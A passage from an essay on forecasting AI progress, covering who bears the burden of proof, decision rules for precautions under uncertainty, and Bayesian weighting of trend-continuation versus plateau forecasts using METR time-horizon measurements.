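Tom Davidson and a co-author replied to critics of this kind in *rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one and faces much less serious objections. The weak version claims less, so it needs less evidence. They also defend the strong version with a mathematical model, which assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the computing power available to run AI researchers. A reader objected that AI copies are identical, while each human researcher brings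 new ideas and training. Davidson's co-author replied that copies of one talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a few copies might help in proportion, but that a company staffed entirely by them would share all her blind spots. Neither had a measurement of how much extra copies add, so Thorstad's demand for evidence still stands for the strong version.

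### Fast capabilities, slow society

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that optimists and skeptics about current AI methods both expect benchmark scores to keep rising but disagree about whether the gains will carry over to genuinely novel tasks. According to the review, the most informative evidence will probably come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more.

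Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and accept the trend default for capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that calling AI "normal" does not play down its impact, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

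Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Others reply that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply and then ask how to make trials faster. They complain that people who take the technology seriously often ignore such obstacles, and that those who do see them often want to preserve them.

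A forecast of rapid social change needs everything that a forecast of rapid capability growth needs, plus evidence that the obstacles to social change will be overcome. If someone gives fast capability growth an 80 percent chance, and fast social change a 40 percent chance if the capabilities arrive, the chance of both is 32 percent. A person who cites METR's chart as evidence for a transformed economy has supported the first estimate but still has to argue for the second.

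Kapoor and colleagues also bear a burden of proof, because more capable AI might remove some of the obstacles. As evidence that it can't yet, they point to a gap between tasks with checkable answers, on which AI has improved rapidly, and long, open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. They rightly plan to repeat the test regularly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most findings about what agents can't do concern models that developers have since replaced, so researchers need to test each new model.

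### Do the stakes decide who must prove what?

Some people argue that the burden depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it can fall on different sides even when the evidence is the same. Someone who urges friends to put their savings into AI stocks has to show that the trend will hold, because the friends lose money if progress stalls. If continued progress is itself the danger, the person who dismisses the danger has to show that the trend will stop.

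This is good advice about what to do, but the stakes don't change how likely the trend is to continue. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI reaches some level at 10 percent when thinking about investments and at 60 percent when thinking about dangers. When thinking about investments, they would be willing to sell a contract that pays $100 if AI reaches that level for $10. When thinking about dangers, they would be willing to buy it back for $60, losing $50 whether or not AI reached the level.

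Keeping one probability still allows for different decisions. Suppose that the chance of reaching the level is 30 percent, that reaching it would cause a loss of 100, and that a precaution costing 10 would prevent the loss completely. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100, or 30. With it, the cost is 10, so the precaution is worth taking. More generally, a precaution is worthwhile when

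probability > cost of the precaution ÷ (loss × share of the loss that it prevents)

Here the threshold is 10 percent. If the precaution prevented only half of the loss, the threshold would be 20 percent and the precaution would still be worthwhile. If it prevented a quarter, the threshold would be 40 percent and the precaution would not be worthwhile.

Now suppose the same person can stake 100 on an investment that earns a profit of 150 if AI reaches the level and loses the whole stake otherwise. The expected result is 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 100, a loss of 25. This person should turn down the investment and pay for the precaution, believing in both cases that AI will probably not reach the level. The precaution has a 70 percent chance of proving unnecessary, but that would not make it a mistake. If losing 100 would be ruinous, the person can reasonably pay more than 30 to avoid it, because the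 last dollars lost matter more than the first, even though the probability is still 30 percent.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* makes a similar argument for institutions. An institution that prepares "has lost nothing" if progress plateaus, while one that waits for a plateau has to cope with larger changes in less time if the trend continues. But the first institution has lost what it spent on preparing, 10 in the example. If preparing cost 40, an institution facing a 30 percent chance of losing 100 would do better to accept the risk.

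The point about time is better, because waiting is often a third option. Suppose that in a year everyone will know whether AI is going to reach the level. If the precaution will work just as well then, waiting costs 0.3 × 10, or 3 on average, compared with 10 for acting now. If a late precaution costs the same but prevents only half of the loss, waiting costs 0.3 × (10 + 50), or 18 on average, so acting now is better. The case for early action therefore depends on evidence that late action works badly.

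High stakes don't remove the need to estimate a probability. If a large enough loss justified any precaution, however unlikely the loss, people would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine. Excessive caution also does harm. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

### Does anyone need the burden if everyone states a probability?

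On the Bayesian view, the burden of proof is a crude substitute for a probability. A court needs a rule for doubtful cases because it has to reach a verdict, but two people discussing AI can each say how likely they think each outcome is. If one says 30 percent and the other says 60, neither has to prove the other wrong, and both can revise their estimates as evidence arrives.

The view works well when people start from similar probabilities. When they don't, the burden comes back as the amount of evidence it takes to convince someone. By Bayes' rule, the evidence has to multiply the odds by

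target odds ÷ starting odds

The table gives this factor for three starting points. A factor of 99 means the evidence is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Starting probability | Factor needed to reach 50% | Factor needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,881 |
| 10% | 9 | 171 |
| 50% | 1 | 19 |

Thorstad's maxim follows because a claim with a low starting probability needs strong evidence. But the table doesn't show which row is right. People who find transformative AI "too wild" start in the top row because the world rarely changes so fast, while a trend forecaster might start in the bottom row because METR's trend line has held. So saying "the burden is on you" often asserts a starting probability without defending it, and it helps to ask the speaker which historical record that probability is based on.

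People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how strongly a new result would favor one view. A result that is 20 times as likely if growth continues as if it stalls would raise one person's probability of continued growth from 1 percent to 17 percent, and another's from 50 percent to 95 percent. The first person would need more evidence to become as confident as the second. The trend forecaster's task is therefore to find results that would be very unlikely if progress were about to stall, and the skeptic's is to predict something that the trend makes unlikely.

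### Mixing the two defaults

A forecaster can give each default a weight and adjust the weights as new measurements come in. Suppose that in November 2026 a forecaster gives illustrative weights of 70 percent to the trend, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and 30 percent to no change from the current horizon of 27 hours. A year later, the horizon would be about 270 hours if the trend continued and still 27 hours if it did not change.

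The weighted average of the two forecasts is 0.7 × 270 + 0.3 × 27, or about 197 hours. That average describes the forecast poorly, because the forecaster expects a figure near 270 or near 27 and probably nothing in between. Someone planning for next year should prepare for both outcomes, with more weight on the higher one.

To update the weights, the forecaster has to decide how far a measurement could fall from the truth. Let s be the typical error in doublings, and assume that errors follow a bell curve. If the trend predicts a rise of μ doublings and the measurement shows x, then

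new odds on the trend = old odds × e^(μ × (x − μ/2) / s²)

After 3.6 months, the trend predicts one doubling. With s equal to 1, a result of 54 hours raises the weight on the trend only from 70 to 79 percent, and a result of 27 hours lowers it to 59 percent. So a single disappointing model is weak evidence of a stall. After a year, μ is 3.33 and the results are much stronger evidence, as the table shows.

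| Horizon measured after one year | Weight on the trend, errors of one doubling | Weight on the trend, errors of two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 1% | 37% |
| 86 hours | 70% | 70% |
| 270 hours | 99.8% | 90% |

The right-hand column matters because METR's measurements have become less precise as horizons have lengthened. Someone who trusts the chart less should change their mind more slowly, in either direction. The starting weights matter less as the evidence improves. A skeptic who began with only 20 percent on the trend would move to 98 percent after a 270-hour result if the typical error were one doubling, but only to 50 percent if it were two doublings. A skeptic who began at zero would stay there, because zero times any factor is zero.

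The middle row of the table shows a weakness of the method. A result of 86 hours suggests that both forecasts are wrong, but it leaves their weights unchanged because it is the same number of doublings from each. A slower trend, doubling every 7.2 months, would have predicted it exactly. If the forecaster had given that trend 10 percent at the start and split the rest 70 to 30 as before, its weight would rise to 31 percent, assuming errors are typically one doubling.

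In early 2026 a forecaster could have given equal weight to METR's trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, and to the single sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted, which implied a ceiling of three to four hours. For February the trend predicted about three hours, close to the sigmoid's forecast, and the measured value of about 12 hours was far above both. For November the trend predicted about seven hours. The measured value was 27 hours, which favored the trend over the sigmoid by roughly 13 to 1 and would have raised the trend's weight from 50 to 93 percent. The forecaster would have been nearly certain of a trend that was too low by a factor of four, because neither model allowed for faster growth.
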